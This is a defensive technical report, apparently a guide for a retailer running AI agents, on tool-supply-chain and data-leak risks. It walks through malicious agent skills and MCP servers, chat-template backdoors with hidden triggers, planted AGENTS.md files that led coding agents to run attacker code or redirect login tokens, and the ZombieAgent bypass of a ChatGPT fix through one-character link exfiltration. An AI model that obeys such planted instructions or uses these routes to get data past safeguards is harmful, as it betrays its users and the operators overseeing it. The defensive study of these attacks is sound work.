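A retailer can also choose an honest tool but install a different one with a similar name. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in the summer of 2025. On npm, a large public catalogue of JavaScript packages, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about 81% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are presumably honest developers who picked the same obvious name, which makes a fake hard to spot.

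Many registries only link to code stored elsewhere, usually on GitHub, and the links become outdated. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed theirs. Anyone could register the old account names and put new code behind the listings. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally pasted into public setup examples. Five still worked, and an attacker might be able to use one to edit a legitimate server's code directly.

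Names can cause problems even after a tool is installed. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, regardless of which one the model had chosen. Cursor classified this as a functional issue when the researchers reported it.

### How many bad ones are out there?

Criminals began publishing malicious skills almost as soon as skill registries opened. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published there between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, shared one control server and tricked users into running commands that stole passwords and wallet keys.

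Several security companies then tried to measure the problem. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Bitdefender estimated the malicious share at about 17% for the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, another public registry. For MCP servers, VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) flagged nearly 8% as possibly malicious.

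| Who counted | What they examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early OpenClaw skills | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 ClawHub skills | 341 malicious | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills on two registries | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal | 17,845 MCP repositories | Flagged as possibly malicious | Nearly 8% |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 MCP listings | 18 suspicious descriptions | 0.06% |

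The counts differ partly because they measure different things. Snyk's 76 are cases that people confirmed by hand. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which seems to describe the same scan, counts each skill once, however many versions it had. The counts also depend on the date. One group uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub within three days, so the malicious share could rise sharply and fall again as soon as the registry deleted them.

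Li and Gao searched MCP server descriptions only for certain suspicious words, and most of their 18 matches were demonstrations that researchers had published. They separately found 833 servers with exploitable flaws, but such flaws are usually accidental. VirusTotal similarly warns about its own 8% figure that careless code can look malicious.

Automated vulnerability counts can also shrink a lot on review. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in 19,000 MCP repositories. A second pass removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000. A different model then checked a random 2,287 of those, before any human review, and accepted only 438 (19%).

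Most of these numbers come from companies that sell security products, with Li and Gao's the main exception. The vendors' numbers may still be accurate, but a company that sells scanners has little reason to publish a small one. None of the numbers measures the chance that a tool the retailer wants is malicious, which depends on what the retailer searches for and how it chooses.

### Two skills that looked popular

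Retailers, like other users, tend to choose tools with many installs, and attackers know this. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills on skills.sh whose install counter had passed 1.7 million. Zenity traced their presence on the registry's trending list back to 11 July 2026, and they were still on it on 1 August. Defenders had caught other uploads by the same attacker within two hours.

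According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once the copies had built up installs, the attackers added instructions to collect and send out passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The number of victims is unknown because the 1.7 million figure is for installs, and one person or automated system can install a skill many times. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but removal does not delete installed copies.

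A June 2026 test by the security company AIR shows that a skill's good reputation is weak evidence that it is safe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR wrote a skill for building web pages and submitted it to a GitHub collection with around 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The new skill then appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR also bought an Instagram advert. It says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts, and passed every skill scanner it tried. The skill collected only email addresses.

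The file contained nothing for the scanners to detect. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined it and found ordinary setup steps that send the agent to a documentation page for further instructions. AIR owned the page's domain, which resembled the real product's, and changed the page's contents after the review. Hoppe could check the file and its path into the collection, but the figure of 26,000 is AIR's own claim. The file was still in the collection three months later.

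### Does pinning a version help?

Both cases seem to support the standard advice to pin a tool, which means installing one approved version and refusing updates until someone has reviewed them. But Li and Gao point out that a common way of starting MCP servers fetches the newest version from npm every time, so the publisher can change what the agent runs by releasing a new version.

The best case for pinning is postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email through an agent. After a series of harmless versions, a release in 2025 began secretly copying outgoing messages to its author. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version was safe. But pinning fails in several other situations:

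| Situation | Does a pin help? |
|---|---|
| An honest version turns bad, as with postmark-mcp | Yes |
| A copied skill turns bad after gaining installs, as on skills.sh | Only for those who pinned it before the change |
| The skill sends the agent to a web page that changes, as in AIR's test | No, because the file stays the same |
| The tool was malicious from the start | No, it preserves the malicious version |
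| The tool runs on the publisher's server | No, because the publisher can change the code there |

The fourth situation occurs in practice because many attackers don't build up trust first. The 386 skills that OpenSourceMalware found in the second wave on ClawHub all appeared within three days and delivered malware, so there was little time for a harmless version that anyone could have pinned.

A pin is also useless if nothing checks it. In the Plugin4Shell flaw of September 2026, the software recorded pins but never verified them, so the agent could load files that differed from the approved version. Version labels are also unreliable because attackers can move them, as the Trivy attackers did when they moved 76 trusted labels to malicious code. A useful pin records a hash of the files, and the host must recompute that hash each time it loads them.

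For a remote tool, the retailer can at least pin the definition given to the model. Rashidi recommends that the host store a hash of the approved definition and require approval again if the server returns a different one. This would expose a new description or input, but not a change to the tool's code or output. For anything that handles customer records, the retailer should prefer a tool it can run on its own systems.

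Pinning also delays security fixes, because a pinned tool doesn't get them until someone reviews the next version. Many servers seem to contain exploitable flaws, so this delay is a real risk, and someone has to review updates regularly.

### Signatures, rewritten descriptions and private lists

Signed definitions go further than hashes. The publisher signs the tool's name, description and version, and the host rejects any definition without a valid signature. Rashidi discusses one such proposal, ETDI, which also ties each tool to a set of permissions. Signatures should stop an attacker from taking over an abandoned listing or impersonating a known publisher, unless the attacker also has the signing key. They don't stop a dishonest publisher from signing a malicious description. Rashidi adds that a signed definition can still contain invisible text.

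Another approach is to throw away the publisher's description and write a new one from the code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, automated this in three steps:

1. A program works out which parts of the code the tool can actually reach, and a language model removes whatever is irrelevant.
2. The system strips out comments and shortens long names, since either could contain hidden instructions, and a model writes a description of what is left.
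3. The system runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claim that turns out to be false.

The new descriptions raised the agent's task success by an average of 4.3% on 52 tools from 12 servers. Each description took about 26 seconds and cost just over a cent. The descriptions also made the agent less likely to choose a tool with missing functions. But when the researchers removed a tool's security checks instead, the agent still chose the weakened version 41.6% of the time.

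The method works less well against an attacker who expects it. When Ye and colleagues let an attacker plant misleading names in the code and improve them over 15 rounds, the attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. They call the method resilient because the rate didn't keep rising, but a defence that fails about half the time is not enough on its own. The method also needs the source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious. Ye and colleagues argue that attackers rarely hide malicious code in tools because malware detection works well, but VirusTotal missed nearly all the tools in *MalTool*.

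A private allow-list is a catalogue of approved tools, and the retailer's agents may install nothing else. It is the simplest of the four measures and probably the most useful. It keeps employees from installing tools they see in Instagram adverts, and it reduces the number of tool descriptions that can interfere with each other. Its protection depends on how well the retailer reviews each tool, because a malicious tool that gets onto the list will reach every agent. Hu, Fan and colleagues recommend allow-lists but did not test them.

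| Defence | What it stops | When it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Some malicious code, a few malicious descriptions | Delayed or downloaded code, linked pages | Large tests, with very uneven results |
| Signed definitions | Impersonation, changes by outsiders | Dishonest publisher, stolen key | A proposal, with no attack tests discussed here |
| Regenerated descriptions | False claims and instructions in descriptions | Malicious code, misleading names in code | 52 tools, and about half of adapted attacks succeeded |
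| Private allow-list | Anything that nobody approved | A bad tool passes review | No direct test |

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) explain why so much of this work still leaves gaps. They assigned each known attack to the first part of the system that could stop it, then looked at where existing defences operate. Most protect the tool itself, while the host, the network connection and the registry have much less protection. The retailer cannot fix the registry, but it controls the host, which is the last place a program can check a call before it happens.

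### An admission checklist

The retailer could put the parcel tracker through the following steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Decide whether to install anything.** Of the real tools that Hu, Jia and colleagues collected, 88% had fewer than 100 lines of code. An engineer could often write the same thing in an afternoon, which removes the publisher from the problem altogether. Hoppe gives the same advice for skills.
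2. **Find the publisher outside the registry.** Follow the link from the courier company's own website and check that the account behind it is the original one. This catches lookalike names and hijacked listings. Ignore stars and install counts.
3. **Read exactly what the model will read.** Print the full definition, including every input description and default setting, and reject it if it contains invisible characters. Look for any mention of other tools, private files or logging. This catches most malicious descriptions and some interference, but not misleading error messages.
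4. **Read the code and follow every link.** At under 100 lines, this is realistic for most tools. Reject a skill that tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a page its publisher can change, which would have stopped AIR's skill. Then run a scanner with a low false positive rate to catch what the reader missed.
5. **Compare what the tool claims with what it does.** Unit 42 built a scanner on this principle and ran it on 49,943 skills. A skill fails if it uses an ability that it did not declare, such as network access. It also fails if it declares an ability that it never uses, but that is nearly always leftover text from a template. This can catch a malicious tool that contains no known malware.
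6. **Run the agent with and without the tool.** Give it the same ordinary requests in a sealed environment, with canaries in the customer records and all the usual tools connected. Compare every call and its inputs. This should catch extra logging calls and altered email addresses. Even in the combination where *Log-To-Leak* worked least often, five requests would have a 99% chance of triggering it at least once. A tool that waits for a trigger can still pass.
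7. **Copy the approved files into a private catalogue.** Install only from there, and have the host check the hash at every start. For a remote tool, check the hash of its definition and switch the tool off if it changes. This catches later changes to anything the retailer has stored, and the Plugin4Shell problem too, if someone tests that the host really refuses an altered file.
8. **Limit what the tool may do once admitted.** The host can require separate approval before data from one server goes to another, and network restrictions can block unknown destinations. These are the only steps here that still work when the review was wrong.

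An update should go through steps 3 to 7 again, though a reviewer who compares it with the approved version will usually have only a few lines to read. The retailer should also record which agents have each tool, so that if a registry deletes a malicious skill, the retailer knows which copies it still has to remove.

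## Changing prompts, templates and memory rules without reopening a leak

A tool that passed every admission check can still start to leak after someone edits a prompt elsewhere in the agent. Whether data gets out depends on everything the agent is running with at the time: the weights, the chat template, the system prompt, the memory policy, the search settings, the tools and the guardrail. Call that whole set a configuration, C. For a source of private data s and an exit e, the retailer wants to know

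L(s, e; C),

the probability that data from s leaves through e in one session. A team that says it has closed a leak has at best shown that this probability is small for one C. Any change produces a new configuration, and the old test result says nothing definite about it, even if the model is exactly the same.

### One leak, closed and reopened

Suppose the retailer sells gifts. When a gift's recipient asks about a late parcel, the agent looks up the order and the buyer's record, and sometimes mentions the buyer's home address in its reply. An employee adds a rule to the system prompt forbidding the agent to repeat anything from a looked-up customer record to someone who isn't the account holder. The team runs 300 test conversations in which a recipient asks about an order. It finds no address in any reply and closes the ticket.

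Two months later, an engineer changes the memory policy because customers are tired of explaining the same problem twice. The agent used to save its notes under the customer's account. It now saves a summary of each session under the order number and reads it whenever anyone writes about that order. A buyer tells the agent she has moved and gives her new address, which goes into the summary. The next day the recipient asks about the parcel, and the agent replies that the delay may be due to the buyer's move to 14 Elm Street.

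| | Before the rule | After the rule | After the memory change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the reply | Order lookup | None found | Summary filed under the order |
| Does the rule cover it? | No rule yet | Yes | No, because the text didn't come from a lookup |
| Result of the team's test | Leak | Pass | Pass |

The old test still passes because each test conversation starts with an empty memory, so there is no summary to read back. Nobody attacked the agent, and the rule is still in the prompt.

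A broader rule, such as never revealing one customer's details to another, might have prevented this. But the model would have to work out whose details the summary contains, and a summary filed under an order may not make that clear. Going back to a separate store for each customer would be more reliable, since the recipient's session would never receive the buyer's notes.

### What routine memory settings change

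Even a setting that looks purely technical can have a large effect on how much an agent leaks. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker asks the agent, in varied wording, to output the earlier requests it has just fetched as examples. With GPT-4o and 200 stored records, 30 such prompts extracted 50 people's requests from a healthcare agent and 26 from a shopping agent. The researchers then varied the size of the memory and whether it searches for similar records by comparing meanings, as a retrieval index does, or by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another.

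| Agent | Search method | Extracted from 50 records | From 200 | From 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| Healthcare | Meaning | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Shopping | Edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| Shopping | Meaning | 18 | 26 | 34 |

If an engineer switched the shopping agent's memory search from matching by meaning to matching by edit distance, perhaps to save money on embeddings, the number of extracted requests would rise from 26 to 46. Keeping records for longer also exposes more people in total, although each person's risk falls because the same 30 prompts extract a smaller share of the stored records.

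Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared several sources and exits in one framework, which separates the private items an agent selects for a request from those an outsider can recover. They tested five models, sending 30 extraction requests to each setup and repeating this with five random seeds. They counted how often at least one selected item leaked and how often all of them did.

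| Source and exit | At least one item leaked | Every selected item leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare memory, through the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping memory, through the agent's web actions | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, through the answer | 80% to 98% | 0% to 21% |
| Tool workflow, through inputs sent to the tool | 27% to 100% | 26% to 100% |
| Tool workflow, through the tool's echoed output | 37% to 100% | 36% to 100% |

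The last two rows use the same task and data, so they show the effect of the exit most clearly. GPT-4o leaked every selected item in 49% of attempts when the attacker could see the tool's inputs, and in 100% when the attacker received the tool's output. A developer who starts showing tool results to customers for transparency may be making this change.

Huang, Wu and colleagues also conclude that memory is a special, near-saturated case. Their comparison of memory with other sources is weaker, because the memories held 200 records while the other sources held only five, and the agents fetched different numbers of items. Three of the five models leaked retrieved documents in exactly 80% of attempts, with no variation between seeds, which suggests the test requests determined the figure more than the models did.

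When the researchers increased the number of fetched documents from two to four, the share of attempts in which MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something rose from 95% to 100%. The rate of complete leaks fell from 21% to 6%, so a team that counted only those would have recorded an improvement.

The wording of the request mattered even more. When the researchers removed the explicit requests for private data from the tool tests, leakage fell to between 0% and 6.7%. An agent could therefore pass a test made up only of ordinary questions and still leak private data when explicitly asked for it.

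### Leaks that take many sessions to appear

In the gift case, the agent gave the address to the wrong person. Memory can also increase what the retailer's own records reveal about a customer, which matters if somebody later steals them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated this with 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes (age, income, disability and so on) taken from one real respondent in US census data. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who talked with a support agent over 80 sessions. Each user went through the simulation twice, once with an agent that could read its summaries of earlier sessions and once with an agent that wrote summaries but could not read them. Leakage here means the weighted share of attributes that a model could correctly infer from the summaries.

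With four different models as the support agent, final leakage averaged 59.3% when the agent could read its memory and 53.3% when it couldn't. The difference came from the agent's ordinary attempts to help. If a user once mentions changing shifts, the agent later assumes shift work in its advice, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the next summary records both. To test whether this cycle reinforces itself, the researchers removed mentions of some attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. New disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect on single replies would predict.

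Most of the increase disappeared when the researchers instructed the agent not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. In the two open models tested with this instruction, average leakage fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory access. The share of replies that mentioned an attribute fell from 54% to 12%. Helpfulness stayed about the same, and continuity with earlier sessions, scored on a five-point scale, dropped only from 4.5 to 4.2. Stripping personal details from the summaries before storage cut leakage slightly further, to 51%, but lowered the continuity score to 3.5.

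Kaneko and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three memory formats and another model playing the users. The two figures in each cell are for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

| Memory format | Agent can't read memory | Agent can read memory | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All session summaries | 51%, 58% | 62%, 66% | 52%, 57% |
| Separate facts, updated in place (Mem0) | 48%, 53% | 58%, 63% | 50%, 55% |
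| Only the five most relevant summaries | 51%, 58% | 57%, 61% | 51%, 56% |

The instruction helped in every format, but leakage never fell below 50%, because users keep revealing information that the summaries then record. Some of the measured leakage is also guessing, since a guess that a person has internet access is usually right. The protection also depends on which model reads the summaries. When a stronger model, Kimi K3, read the Qwen summaries, the instruction reduced leakage only from 62% to 58%, compared with 53% without memory access.

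For up to about the first half of the 80 sessions, the Qwen agent with memory leaked less than the one without, because its conversations were shorter. If the retailer had tested its new memory policy for only 20 sessions, it could have concluded that memory improves privacy.

These users were simulated, and the only check against human behaviour was a pilot with eight people. For each of the eight, the system inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without it. This result supports the direction of the effect, but not its size.

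### A template that changes the prompt by itself

Somebody who edits the system prompt can at least see what they've written, but few people ever look at what the chat template does with it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how an attacker can use this. The attacker downloads an open model in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and template into one file, adds a few lines to the template and uploads the file again. For a conversation m, the altered template T′ produces

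T′(m) = π followed by T(m) if the user's latest message contains τ, and T(m) otherwise,

where T is the original template, τ the trigger and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The template runs on every call to the model and places π ahead of the retailer's own system prompt. Filters that check user messages and tool outputs never see π, because it isn't in either of them. Scanning the weights finds nothing either, because they are unchanged.

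Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger appeared, and stayed within about two percentage points of normal when it didn't. In a second test, the altered template was designed to make the models add a web address chosen by the attacker. This attack worked 90% of the time when the address was in plain text, 81% when it was hidden in the page code and 67% when it was encoded.

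They then ran 3,868 agent episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, which give agents tasks in fields such as banking, travel and healthcare. A quarter of the episodes (967) combined the altered template with the trigger, and the rest were controls.

| Model | Attack success on AgentDojo | Attack success on Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% |
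| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | Lowest of the three |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's action happened at most 0.8% of the time without the trigger. On the other benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B selected the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean template, and the backdoor roughly doubled that rate. Qwen3-8B's low score is weak evidence that it resists the attack, because it often ran out of space for its reasoning before it could carry out the hidden instruction.

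The benchmarks' own defences against injected instructions offered little useful protection. Two left Mistral-8B's rate at 78.7% and 82.0%. A third reduced it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent with an altered template sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then finished the purchase normally.

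The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and show that the completed scan of one gave no warnings. The site's scanners look for malware and for files that run unsafe code when loaded, and the template is neither. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a study of nine models on text-classification tasks. A language model asked to judge the templates in that study caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

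The remedy takes little effort. The buyer extracts the template from the file and compares it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. An extra block of up to ten lines will stand out. The buyer must compare the templates themselves, because the prompts they produce would be identical unless one of the sample conversations happened to contain the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical at scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and every customised copy would raise an alarm. That is a problem for Hugging Face, where they counted 3,130 distinct templates. But a retailer with one or two models can review its own template once, store its hash and reject any copy that differs.

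An honest change to a template can also make a model less safe. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a mismatch between the template and the format used in training made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. They also found that safety instructions inside a template can make a model harder to misuse. But if the retailer puts its privacy rule in the template, anyone who later restores the publisher's original as a precaution will delete the rule.

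### Instruction files that nobody installed

The retailer's engineers may use a coding agent to maintain the support agent. Coding agents take part of their prompt from files on disk, such as a text file called AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code) that a developer puts in a project folder. The coding agent treats the file as standing instructions, so anyone who can write to the folder can change the prompt.

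Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an attack of this kind on a customer's computer. A coding agent had tried to install a malicious package, following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like dull engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). A website can save a file to that folder without a click, and operating systems ask for approval before someone uses a downloaded program, but not a text file.

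When the researchers opened OpenAI's Codex in a folder with the planted file, it ran the attacker's code, usually a harmless stand-in for the malware, in more than 90% of attempts. Codex first edited its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later session on any project would load the attacker's command even if the planted file were deleted.

Claude Code resisted the original approach, so the researchers wrote a different file that presented a settings change as a company gateway. The agent made the change about half the time, which sent its requests, each carrying the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* quotes their view that there is no bug to patch, since agents are supposed to follow these files. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un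 fichier* reports that half of Forever Security's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes.

A malicious software library can also write the file. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one wrote an AGENTS.md file that made Codex slow down the program it was working on and omit the change from its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk from a library that is already malicious. That seems fair for this scenario, but the file in the Downloads case arrived without a malicious library.

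Asking people to read such files more carefully may not help much. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which researchers hid a malicious step in the setup guides of 500 software projects, and agents sent out private data in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen people then looked through some of the guides for anything unusual, and none spotted the attack. A program that compares hashes would detect a new or altered file however ordinary it looked. The retailer can list every instruction and settings file its agents load, each with its hash, and refuse to start an agent if the list has changed.

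Developers can also leak settings files by accident. Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 included a developer's local Claude Code settings, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials.

### A fix that did not hold

The clearest documented case of a reopened leak involves ChatGPT. In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email with nearly invisible instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a user's Gmail inbox. Radware reported the flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, on 18 June, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware stated in an announcement carried by CIO Influence (2025) that OpenAI confirmed the fix on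 3 September.

That same month, Radware reported an attack called ZombieAgent that got around OpenAI's protections. ChatGPT now refused to add anything to a web address, so it could no longer put stolen data in one. ZombieAgent supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and the agent leaked the data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. The protection never applied because the agent only followed links exactly as given, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The attack could also continue beyond the session by storing its rules in the agent's memory, according to KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*.

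OpenAI patched this with a second fix in mid-December. The only available description comes from an aggregator, Particle.news, whose *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the agent no longer opens links from emails, with some exceptions. If so, the second fix restricts opening links, whereas the first blocked only one way of using them to leak data.

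Claude Code may be a second example. Check Point found that a project file could redirect a session through an attacker's server and expose its keys, and ETN reports that this flaw has been fixed. Forever Security achieved the same result by using a file to persuade the agent to make the change itself. The connection is inferred from two separate reports, and the researchers may have exploited different weaknesses.

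| Evidence | Did a closed leak reopen? |
|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, then ZombieAgent | Yes, on a live service, through a new attack |
| Redirected Claude Code sessions | Arguably, also through a new attack |
| Memory extraction, *Observable Channels* and *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* | No, these compare leakage under different settings |
| Altered chat templates | No, these create a new backdoor |
| The planted AGENTS.md file | No, this was a new attack on a customer |

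In each of the first two rows, an attacker found a new path. There seems to be no public case of a company reopening its own closed leak through an innocent change to a prompt or memory rule, as the retailer did. The experiments make such accidents very plausible, and companies have little reason to announce them, but how often they happen is unknown.

### A canary for every source and exit

The retailer can guard against such accidents with a regression test, which reruns the same checks after every change to confirm that what used to work still does. The retailer first plants a different canary in each source of private data, so that a leaked canary also shows which source leaked.

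| Source | Canary |
|---|---|
| Customer records | An invented buyer with a unique address and phone number |
| Memory | A detail that another invented customer mentioned in an earlier session |
| Help index | A fake reference number in an article for staff only |
| System prompt | A unique phrase with no other use |
| Stored credentials | A fake access key that raises an alarm if anyone tries it |

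The exits are the reply, outgoing emails, the inputs that the agent sends to tools, and web requests. Anything the retailer shows to customers, such as tool results, counts as an exit too. With five sources and five exits there are 25 channels to watch. The test could run like this:

1. **Record the configuration.** Store a hash of the weights, template, prompt, memory policy, tool definitions, guardrail and instruction files, along with the search settings. For a rented model, record the version that the operator reports.
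2. **Fill the memory.** Run several sessions as one invented customer before testing as another. This step would have caught the leak of the buyer's address. For a change to the memory policy, some invented customers need dozens of sessions.
3. **Hold three kinds of conversation.** Use ordinary requests, direct attempts to get the private data, and the exact conversation behind every leak that the team has ever closed.
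4. **Record everything at the exits.** Capture emails and network traffic outside the agent, in a sealed copy of the system.
5. **Search for the canaries.** Look for fragments and encoded versions as well as exact copies. Flag every request to an unfamiliar server, whatever it contains.
6. **Break the agent on purpose.** Remove the privacy rule and check that the test now fails. If it still passes, the test isn't reaching the leak that the rule was meant to stop.

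The fifth step needs more than a text search. Huang, Wu and colleagues had people read 200 outputs, 100 of which contained private information. An exact search missed 12 of those 100 because the agent had paraphrased the information. A canary such as "works nights at a bakery" will often come out as advice about sleeping during the day, so a person or a second model has to read at least some of the replies. Even a search for fragments would miss an attack like ZombieAgent, because each request carries only one character.

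The retailer should run the test after any change to the recorded configuration, however small. It should also run it on a schedule, to catch changes that nobody reported, such as a new version of a rented model or an employee's prompt edit.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

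p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials, p is 0.99%. The team that closed the gift ticket could say, with 95% confidence, that the address leaked in fewer than about 1% of such conversations. If the retailer handles 40,000 of them a month, there could still be almost 400 leaks. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean trials.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions give much less information than 300 different conversations. A trial also counts for a source only if the agent read that source. If the agent fetched something from memory in 60 of the 300 conversations, the bound for leaks from memory is 4.9%. If the team wants to be 95% confident about all 25 channels at once, 300 trials per channel give a bound of about 2%.

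A clean run is also weaker evidence when the team has tried several times. Suppose a change causes a leak in 0.5% of conversations. It has a 22% chance of passing a test of 300 conversations. If engineers treat failures as flukes and allow up to three runs, its chance of passing at least once rises to 53%. A single leaked canary should therefore block the change until someone has explained the leak.

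Rare triggers are a different problem. If a trigger occurs in one query in 10,000, the chance that 300 random queries all miss it is

0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

This is consistent with the 1% bound, because one in 10,000 is far below 1%. But a retailer that receives 10,000 queries a day would leak about one customer's data every day while its tests nearly always passed. A test would need about 30,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it as often as they like, so an average over ordinary traffic does not measure the risk from a deliberate attack.

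Running more random tests is therefore a poor way to look for a backdoor in anything that people can read. Comparing a template, prompt, memory rule or instruction file with an approved copy takes seconds and shows any added lines, however rare the trigger is. For a backdoor in the weights, the retailer has to rely on the imperfect scans described earlier and on limiting what the agent can send out if the scans miss something.

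## Restricting where an agent can send data

Some poisoning will probably get past every check on the agent's components, so the retailer also has to consider how data could leave. Willison (2026) argues that, of the three conditions for data theft, the agent's ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He also prefers fixed mechanisms to an AI system that judges each request, because a clever enough attack can subvert that system too.

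### Fewer ways out

An outbound allow-list names the servers that the agent's software may contact, and a program outside the model blocks every other connection. This should stop the simplest backdoors, which send data to the attacker's own server.

An allowlist works badly when a permitted site accepts uploads from anyone. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that code-hosting sites, package catalogues and online forms all do this, so an attacker can have the agent post data there and collect it later. Wildcards cause a similar problem. If the retailer permits every address under a cloud provider's domain to reach its own storage, it also permits storage that an attacker rents from the same provider. In January, Willison (2026) described how PromptArmor got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which was on the default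 allowlist.

The list also can't block a stolen customer record while allowing an order confirmation, since both go through the same mail server. Private data can also leave through a permitted search tool as part of the search request, which is how Zhang and Pei disguised it.

The list should control network connections, because rules that match the text of commands are easy to get around. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, which checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. An agent that can run Python can also do what a forbidden command does without using that command.

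Giving each tool its own credentials limits what it can reach. The order lookup could hold a key that opens only the logged-in customer's record, and the email tool could hold one that sends mail but can't read the database, so an attacker who compromises the email tool doesn't get the database. But the agent uses both tools, so it can still read a record with one and send the text with the other. The attacker also doesn't always need the retailer's keys. In the Cowork case, the attacker supplied a key to their own account, and the agent uploaded the files there.

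Removing unneeded tools can help much more. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the AgentDojo benchmark with hostile instructions in the data. An undefended agent carried out 152 attacks. When the model first discarded every tool the task didn't need, the number fell to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the task did need, such as email. A poisoned model could also keep whichever tool it needs to leak data, so the retailer's staff should choose the tools for each type of request.

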